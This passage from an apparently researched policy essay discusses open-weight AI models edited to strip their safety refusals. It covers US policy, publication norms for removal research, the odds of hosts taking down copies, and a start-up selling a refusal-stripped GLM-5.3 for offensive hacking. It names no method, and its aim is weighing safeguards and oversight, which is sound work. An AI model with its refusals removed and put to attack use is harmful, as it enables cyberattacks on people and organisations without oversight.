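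People who edit models use whatever models are available. The share of new edited models that were based on Chinese ones rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. A rule that stopped only American releases would probably change which models people edit more than how many they edit.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced voluntary pre-release safety checks, but these don't cover open models, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). At that point no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

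People disagree about whether the evidence has since become strong enough. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants more open American models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, and both have commercial reasons for their views. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that on 6 October 2026 the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

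Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, so a month with no attack publicly attributed to a model is weak evidence of safety. A disclosed vulnerability is also weak evidence of harm, because disclosure isn't an attack and someone defending the software may have found the flaw with a hosted model.

Controlling the release of weights would probably prevent more harm from future models than any publication norm. It would still depend on removal research, because a regulator who relies on a safeguard when approving a release needs someone to test whether that safeguard works. Release controls also come too late for models that people have already downloaded, so edited copies of those models would still need a publication norm.

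### People who ignore the norms

Publication norms, like licences, mainly restrain people who were already careful. Navaie treats adopting strict standards as a coordination problem in which whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. Many producers of edited models may never hear of a research norm, since 61% of the producers in 10a Labs' data published only one model.

Even so, people who ignore the norms may rely on the work of people who follow them. The November 2025 tool, for example, built on published research. Restraint in publishing can affect the developers of such tools only while they don't yet know the method, so it is worth much more effort when a safeguard has been defeated for the first time than when a finding is another small variation on a known method.

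Once edited models are public, the sites that host them have more influence than researchers do, but removing one is harder than it sounds. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original edited models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers. (An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so these counts are rough.) If a host has a chance $f$ of finding and removing each file, independently of the others, its chance of removing an original and all $c$ of its copies is

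$$f^{\,c+1}.$$

With $f = 0.9$, the chance is 73% for two copies and 35% for nine. One prolific producer's models averaged more than nine copies each. Copies on other sites would remain in any case.

Rules for the few largest repackagers would be a better approach than pursuing individual producers. They would affect much more of the supply, because three accounts made 52% of the copies, although others could take over the work. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models persist, according to 10a Labs.

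Companies are easier to influence than anonymous uploaders. 商傳媒 describes a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3, edited to remove refusals, for offensive hacking and security tests. The company keeps some limits, and its models still won't write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight. If researchers gave such models only to vetted testers, lawmakers and payment firms could cite that standard when asking the company how it checks its customers, although the norm wouldn't change what the company sells.
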